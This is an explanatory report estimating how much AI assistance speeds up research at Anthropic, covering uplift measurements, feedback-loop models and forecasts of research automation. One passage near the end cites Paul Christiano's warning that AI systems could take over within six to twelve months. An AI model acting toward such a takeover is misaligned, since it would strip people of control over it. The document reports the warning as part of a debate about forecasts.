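Estimates of uplift, meaning how much more productive people are with AI than without it, can show whether AI is a plausible cause of the faster progress at Anthropic. Benchmark scores can't show why progress sped up. METR's central guesses imply that Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Estimates for mid-2026 suggest a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5. Anthropic had better models by October, so 1.7 is possible, but it would require more uplift than most careful estimates support.

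### From faster coding to faster progress

AI helps researchers most with writing code, but it speeds up overall progress much less than it speeds up coding. Researchers also have to think, read results and talk to colleagues. Their experiments need computation, and writing code faster doesn't give a company more chips. New models also improve partly because companies use more computation to train them, regardless of what researchers discover.

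Suppose an improvement takes a researcher ten hours, five of coding and five of other work. If AI speeds up only the coding, the researcher's output can at most double, because each improvement would still take five hours even if the coding took no time.

This limit holds only if code can't replace any of the other work, and sometimes it can. A researcher who can build an experiment in minutes may test ten ideas instead of spending a day working out which is most promising. Output could then more than double, though testing ten ideas takes more computation than testing one.

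Computation for experiments is already a large part of the cost of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If researchers work twice as fast with the same number of chips, they have to run smaller experiments or wait longer for results.

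Ryan Greenblatt gives a rule of thumb for these losses in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If staff work L times as fast at everything they do, and have E times as much computation for experiments, then

speed of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

He also guesses that better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. If only the staff get faster,

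speed of overall progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

If staff work twice as fast, algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast. To reach METR's factor of 1.7, staff would have to work more than 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he thinks the labour exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

### What trials of developers found

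The most rigorous way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to choose at random which tasks people can use it on. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on real coding tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took about 20% longer when they could use it.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on software maintenance, so it is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. Its more durable result is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust every survey of uplift.

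METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but the results were less reliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the estimated speedup is probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so the time they recorded for each task was no longer reliable.

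Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Measuring the speedup will get harder as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them for an experiment.

### Kwa's estimate from merged code

Without a good trial, researchers have to infer the speedup from AI from records of what people produce. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

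Thomas Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's first time-horizon study, asked what an eightfold rise would mean for research as a whole. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with that half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. He also assumed that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

In the simplest version of his model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight.

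That version assumes a particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. Kwa's more general model leaves this open, using a number σ that is zero if code can't replace other work at all and rises as it becomes a better substitute. If AI makes each hour of coding s times as productive,

researcher uplift = (½ × s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the square root of s, as in the simple version. The table shows the model's results for three values of σ. Each row uses the coding speed-up that would produce eight times as much code.

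| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so writing eight times as much code requires an extremely large coding speed-up. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

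Anthropic could check this part of the model by recording how its researchers spend their time, a measure Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track. If researchers now spend about a fifth of the day coding, σ is probably close to 0.5.

Kwa's model also casts some doubt on the strict bottleneck argument. If every improvement needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they wrote eight times as much, either code can replace some of the other work, or much of the new code isn't very useful.

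Kwa takes seriously the second possibility, that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, output has really risen by a factor of 4.4, and the uplift falls to 2.1. People also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some may spend more time coding because it has become more fun. The line count covers everyone at Anthropic who writes code, including people who don't do research.

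Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain when the increase happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and later to 8 times the old level, though the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. He concludes that uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. It could be higher, since he assumes that AI helps only with code.

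Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5 times, if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and about half of the code has very little value. The next table applies Kwa's simple model and Greenblatt's rule to the amount of merged code, without adjusting for unnecessary or low-value lines.

| Period | Code per person | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
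|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Eight times as much code would mean that progress by mid-2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before. If Rush's figure is right, the useful code in that quarter was only 2.5 times the old amount, and overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast. Either result would make AI an important cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but neither would be enough on its own to double the rate.

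### Why a reported fourfold gain may be much smaller

In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt thought this was very unlikely to be true in the sense that matters for forecasts. In that sense, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would get as much done if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking.

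People who answer such a survey may instead be comparing the time their current tasks take with the time the same tasks would take without AI. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI on an elaborate chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. That task went ten times as fast. But without AI the researcher would have made a plain table in half an hour and learned nearly as much, so the gain to the research is small.

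They may also be thinking of how many extra colleagues AI is worth. Having four times as many researchers achieves less than having the same researchers work four times as fast, because some research steps have to wait for others. The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to the speedup. Greenblatt says AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than making everyone ten times as fast.

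Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was that Mythos Preview was as useful as making staff 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. By his rule, a 1.55-fold gain makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and a true fourfold gain would make it about 1.75 times as fast. METR's central guess for October therefore requires about as much uplift as Greenblatt had considered very unlikely in the spring. Some of the difference may be real, because the models improved in between. A fourfold gain would double the rate of progress if the labour exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.55, and would raise it by only a third if the exponent is 0.3.

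Anthropic drew a much more reassuring conclusion from its survey. It said that doubling the overall rate of progress would require about ten times the uplift it observed, which means a productivity gain of roughly 40 times. Under Greenblatt's rule, a gain of a little over 5 times would be enough, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to require around 8. By his rule, a true 40-fold gain would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic didn't believe that its staff were four times as productive, or it relied on a model of research that gives labour far less value than the public models do. Greenblatt asked the company to say which, and to publish the survey's questions.

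Survey answers depend heavily on whether the question is about the speed or the value of work. METR (2026) asked a broader group of technical workers about both in the spring. The median answer was that AI made their work 3 times as fast, while the median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the size of all these estimates. The upward trend is easier to believe, because constant exaggeration would raise every answer without creating a trend, although people may remember 2025 poorly.

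### Anthropic's other measures

Companies can also use weak surveys to argue that AI is helping very little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its May review, METR criticised the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

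METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. Later evidence led METR to agree that the risk was very low, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself and Anthropic's internal research tests.

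Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index doesn't rely on staff impressions, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could bias them in a different way.

The rise is large but hard to convert into uplift. If the work that Claude now leads used to take 26% of staff time, and supervising it takes no time, people can do 35% more of everything else (1 divided by 0.74). The gain is smaller if much of that work is work nobody would have done before. But the index leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people still lead, which METR considers the main way AI contributes. The share can't keep growing at this pace, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

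### When the loop would sustain itself

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors worked out how much better models must help research for AI progress to keep speeding up without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. By that estimate, improvements have become harder to find, but effort has grown just fast enough to make up for it.

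They also estimate, from the relation between training computation and scores, that making training 2.7 times as efficient raises the ECI score by about 6.5 points. This factor of 2.7, the base of natural logarithms, is one unit in the formula. The threshold for the remaining term is therefore 1 divided by 6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%.

Doubling efficiency, for example, adds about 4.5 points. If a model that is 4.5 points better doubles the amount of effective research, the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last one. If it more than doubles effective research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

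To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that 3.7 Sonnet gave engineers no clear uplift and used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey as the uplift from Opus 4.8. This works out to ln(4)/16 = 0.0866, or about 9% per point. A 4.5-point improvement would then raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. They concluded that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

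The 9% figure is high in one respect, because it relies on a fourfold gain that is probably too large and applies only to people's work. Using Greenblatt's exponent to account for the computation that experiments need lowers it to about 5%. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than the older ones did. The important test now is whether the latest model makes research 15% more productive than a model one point below it.

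The threshold is just as uncertain. Tripling each year is an older estimate of progress in pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole of training. At that rate, if effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would exceed this threshold, but the 5% estimate would not. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

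Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI helps more with some parts of training than with others, so the bottleneck argument applies again. If two processes each use half of the computation in training and AI eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the total only halves. Some parts can also improve only up to a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

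A METR experiment suggests how quickly the easy gains can run out. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training another 1% faster, so $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

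Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own training-code test looks far better, probably in large part because that test starts from code with much more left to fix. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that pick low-hanging apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches picks many apples at first, then no more unless someone builds a taller robot. Whether AI assistance permanently raises the rate of progress depends on how much harder the improvements each new model can find are than those the last one could.

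### Whether METR's later assessment changes the verdict

METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after the September version of Cunningham's paper. A doubled rate of progress is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, because Anthropic was still adding staff and chips.

A weak loop can greatly increase the effect of those additions. At 9% per point, the loop's strength is 0.0866 × 6.5, or 0.56. If new staff improve efficiency by 1%, the better models that result eventually add another 0.56%, that gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, and so on. The total approaches 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. With the lower estimate of 5% per point, the total is about 1.4%. A loop well below the threshold could therefore account for much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, and progress would settle at a higher rate rather than accelerate without limit.

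METR's assessment makes it more likely that AI has a large effect on research. But it doesn't show how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort, which is the figure needed for Cunningham's condition. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic's training efficiency is growing and how it divides its spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies to publish these numbers, and Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's public report. The judgement that the loop is too weak therefore still holds for the period it covered, up to Opus 4.8, but nobody outside the company can update it for later models.

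Part of the recent gain may also come from a resource that was growing from a small base, as RL computation was in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. A share of computation can't grow 100-fold many times, so once agents take up a large part of the research budget, further uplift will have to come more from better agents than from using more of them. If Anthropic's use of agents has grown in the same way, some of its speed-up is temporary even if AI caused it.

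### The 2024 speed-up came too early

AI assistance can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's first analysis dated the speed-up to April of that year, but Anthropic didn't release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged code at a roughly constant rate through 2024. Even in early 2025, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and the technical workers in its later survey remembered a gain of only 1.3 times. Epoch AI links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, which people developed with little help from AI.

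Companies have therefore roughly doubled the rate of progress once through new methods alone, so a second doubling doesn't prove that AI caused it. The second speed-up also began when AI was still helping relatively little. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025, and the merged code from that quarter implies that AI made overall progress at most about 1.2 times as fast. Models released then also depended on research from earlier months, when AI helped less. By the second quarter of 2026, the same calculation gives 1.5 times. The full effect of that help would appear only in models that Anthropic finished later, such as the three unreleased ones whose training ended between July and October.

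## What each view implies for forecasts of research automation

The date when AI systems reach a time horizon of one working month varies by about a year depending on which measured trend continues, and the date for one working year varies by about two years. Forecasts of research automation differ by much more, because forecasters also disagree about how capable an AI system must be to do research and whether AI's help will keep growing.

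### From a trend to a date

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, METR's figure for models since 2024, it would reach a working month in January 2027. If it doubles every 131 days, the figure since 2023, that would happen in June 2027, and if it doubles every 196 days, the long-run figure, in February 2028.

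The table adds a working year and two rates that change over time.

| Growth from 12 hours in February 2026 | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Doubles every 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Doubles every 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Every 89 days until the end of 2026, then every 196 | January 2027 | December 2028 |
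| First doubling takes 89 days, each later one 10% less | November 2026 | June 2027 |

If progress stepped up once in 2024, the best estimate lies between the first two rows, because the 89-day figure partly reflects the step. The fourth row represents a temporary surge. Its date for a working month is almost the same as the first row's, but its date for a working year is 13 months later. People who disagree about the surge can therefore still agree about the next few months. The last row represents compounding progress.

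METR's newer, longer tasks give a rough check on these growth rates. On these tasks, the best models of November 2026 could finish work that takes about 40 hours, or a working week. If task length had doubled every 89 days from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 113 hours by then. Doubling every 131 days would have given 55 hours, and every 196 days, 33 hours. The 40-hour figure is closest to the two slower rates, but it comes from different tasks and may use a different success rate. If it is right and task length doubles every 3.6 months, as the new results suggest, models will reach a working month in July 2027.

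Relying on the slower trend has also misled forecasters. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but a month later she thought this was too low, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

The dates in the table are not forecasts of research automation. A model with a 50% horizon of one month still fails half of the month-long tasks. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, reaching a working month at 80% takes another six to eight months at the fastest constant rate and 13 to 17 months at the slowest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon much lower at 90% success than at 50%. The tasks used to measure horizons also come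 with a clear goal, which a researcher often has to supply. Nobody knows what horizon on such tasks would let a company do without its researchers.

### How the AI Futures model turns a rate into a forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes a model that tries to bridge this gap. It forecasts several milestones, and much of the confusion about its results comes from mistaking one milestone for another.

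| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

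The model measures capability in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. A method that halves the computation needed for a given level of capability doubles effective compute. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then project its growth from chips, human researchers and AI assistance. As AI takes over more of the coding, and later the choice of experiments, effective compute grows faster, so the next milestone arrives sooner.

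The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses, since perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one, which they preferred, based on coding uplift.

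The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u, must reach U, and its gain doubles every d months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain (the speedup factor minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a speedup factor of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

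Small changes in the inputs move that date a lot. Based on METR's trial with developers, Kokotajlo considered 1.04 to be roughly the lowest possible value for present uplift. With that value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview, imply that the gain doubles every three and a half months, which gives November 2027.

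The revenue method assumes that the leading company's annual revenue grows by a constant factor for each point on the ECI, and the forecasters estimate what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about a year of progress, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he guessed the inputs for all of them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

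### The forecasts move closer

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. During 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
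|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from revised assumptions about time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo reduced his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

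The uncertainty around the August medians is wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and another 10% chance that none would arrive before October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029.

These forecasters disagreed much less about the current pace of progress than about how much further AI had to improve. In August their model started at an ECI score of 161, rising by 15 points a year. If that rate held, the score would rise by about 19 points before Kokotajlo's median date and 51 before Lifland's. Both expected some acceleration, so the gains they thought necessary were probably larger.

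| ECI points a year | 19 points gained by | 51 points gained by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 21 (1.4 times as fast) | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| 29 (1.9 times as fast) | April 2027 | May 2028 |

If the rate of progress nearly doubles, the earlier forecast date comes seven months sooner and the later one twenty months sooner. The two dates are still more than a year apart. Measuring progress better would not remove that gap, because the gap depends on what an AI system must be able to do before a company no longer needs people.

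### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

They concluded that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's estimate that the rate had doubled and its guess that AI accounted for 80% of the increase (2 divided by 1.2, the rate without AI's share). Splitting the speed-up by multiplication instead gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the choice of method makes little difference. METR's uncertainty about the total speed-up matters much more.

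The factor of 1.7 was far above what the group had expected. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. *AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and a factor of 1.7 was five months ahead of that scenario. In August the group had judged that real progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with uplift among the measures furthest behind. Uplift is also one of the hardest measures to estimate, so its sudden move from behind schedule to ahead may partly reflect a change in the estimate rather than in uplift itself.

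To turn the new figure into a date, Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on the automation of its work | late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
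| Keep only runs of the full model that show a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments so that researchers learn more from each one. The first method gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration, but that result depends on how good AI's taste already is. In the typical run that passed the filter in the last row, AI matched a median human researcher by September 2026. In preliminary tests, P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 was level with experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But OpenAI's researchers told their company that agents still lacked taste, and the agents in the NeurIPS trial gave up on promising ideas too early.

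The filter in the last row also treats an uncertain estimate as exact, because it keeps only the runs that match 1.7. Suppose a forecaster expected a factor of 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which gives about a 3% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's figure implies 1.7 with a standard error of 0.3, combining the two gives about 1.44. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a surprising measurement should usually move a forecast only part of the way toward the measured value. Lifland and colleagues did not rely on this filter alone, and the date moved later when they also required the runs to show a factor of 1.2 in May.

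All their dates assume that no company or government substantially slows development on purpose. From August onwards, the group forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible. The dates therefore do not predict when the milestones will actually arrive, since companies may hold back. Several of Anthropic's competitors had already supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

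### How much depends on compounding

If the rate of progress has doubled and stays there, automation comes sooner, but the most dramatic forecasts require a rate that keeps rising. The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implied superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the full version.

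The factors that Lifland and colleagues used, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, illustrate such an extrapolation. The gain from AI grew 3.5 times in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it keeps growing at that rate, the factor reaches about 3.5 in May 2027 and 9.6 in November 2027. In the year to November 2027, the company then makes as much progress as it would make in about 4.1 years without AI. If the factor stays at 1.7, the company makes 1.7 years of progress. Most of the difference comes from two uncertain estimates half a year apart, and an error in the first has a large effect. If the May factor was 1.4, the gain grew only 1.75 times, and the company makes about 2.3 years of progress.

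Lifland and colleagues also consulted Tom Davidson's simple model, which predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain the acceleration without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was too weak to sustain it, at least up to Claude Opus 4.8, and METR's public findings do not show whether this has changed.

A one-time jump would also weaken the case for compounding. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with different trend lines. A jump alone at Claude Mythos Preview did not fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, the factor due to AI would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7. This is one person's informal refit of a few points, so it mainly shows that the public data allow a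 smaller lasting speed-up. The new rate would still be well above the old one, so accepting a jump doesn't by itself justify returning to the old forecasts.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they implied. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic may have sped up partly by giving researchers more computation for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computation for training, but not in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation, so productivity and computation for experiments probably grew together.

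By Greenblatt's rule, doubling the usual computation for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives staff no extra help. With that extra computation, staff need to work only about 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, compared with 5.3 times if only their productivity changes. Someone could still credit AI with this gain if it led the company to spend more on experiments. But a company can't keep raising experimental computation above its trend as easily as it can run a better model, so this gain is less likely to compound.

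Tadepalli also calculated that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computation, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI's staff said they would trade 30% of computation or 40% of headcount for the best agents. Under the same assumptions, this implies that AI makes staff about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

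OpenAI's staff compared the best agents with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out whatever help that model already gave. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. The survey still supports the smaller change on OpenAI's internal capability index. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts that change with METR's finding at Anthropic.

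Google's progress is another reason to doubt that early users of AI assistance have gained a lead that others cannot close. Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with research, but Google DeepMind's new Gemini models then caught up on public benchmarks. If help from internal models were already decisive, catching up should have been difficult for a company with weaker ones. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, however.

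### If messy work improves more slowly

Forecasters predict research automation much later if they extrapolate from results on real tasks. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks that take people several years by 2027, far beyond the time horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own data.

OpenAI's success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 133 minutes in October 2026. The horizon would have to double 6.2 more times to reach a working month. At the five-month doubling time that the same data imply, that would happen around May 2029, almost two years after the July 2027 date from METR's new tasks. At seven months, the doubling time that the METR researcher predicted in 2025 for realistic tasks, it would happen in mid-2030. The 80% horizon starts at only 16 minutes, so it would not reach a working month until about August 2030,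 even at the five-month doubling time.

These dates are probably too late if researchers gave their agents harder tasks as the year went on, because rising difficulty hides improvement. The dates are also based on the assumption that every part of research must reach a one-month horizon. AI could automate most coding and experiments earlier, with people supplying the judgement. That would speed up research, but it wouldn't be enough for a company to prefer AI researchers working alone.

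Tadepalli points out that METR studied progress in AI research, which is weak evidence of how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that beats experts in every field. Law, medicine and laboratory science may need data that automated researchers cannot produce by running more code. The November forecasts assume a fairly short gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but someone could accept their date for the first and still expect the second to come years later.

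### Other forecasters and their record

Zvi thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He agrees that people should have shortened their forecasts, but thinks some now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a serious possibility. In his view, they reacted so strongly to METR because they had ignored earlier statements from the companies.

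Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster with very large numbers of deaths, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. These statements are about possible harm, and "a reasonable chance" is not a median date for automation. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still thought such extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away.

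The November warnings are not independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and many of the others reacted to the same METR assessment, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her article. If METR's estimate is too high, the dates in many of the new forecasts are too early for the same reason.

Forecasts from wider groups put the dates later, but they use different definitions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, taken before reasoning models appeared, whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. A combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the forum post that expects the surge to end in 2026 or 2027, still puts its median for AGI only about three years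 away. Even a temporary surge can bring AI close enough to AGI that progress at the old rate would reach it fairly soon.

An AI system that matches people at research might not speed up progress immediately. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) therefore asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) whether progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. At that rate, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. METR's central estimate, a doubling, is well below that level.

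Recent results have been closer to the forecasts of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. But progress was unusually fast during this period, and people who predicted it well may do worse if it slows.

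Longer forecasts have a mixed record. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had missed something. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later he dropped it as a forecast for AI researchers.
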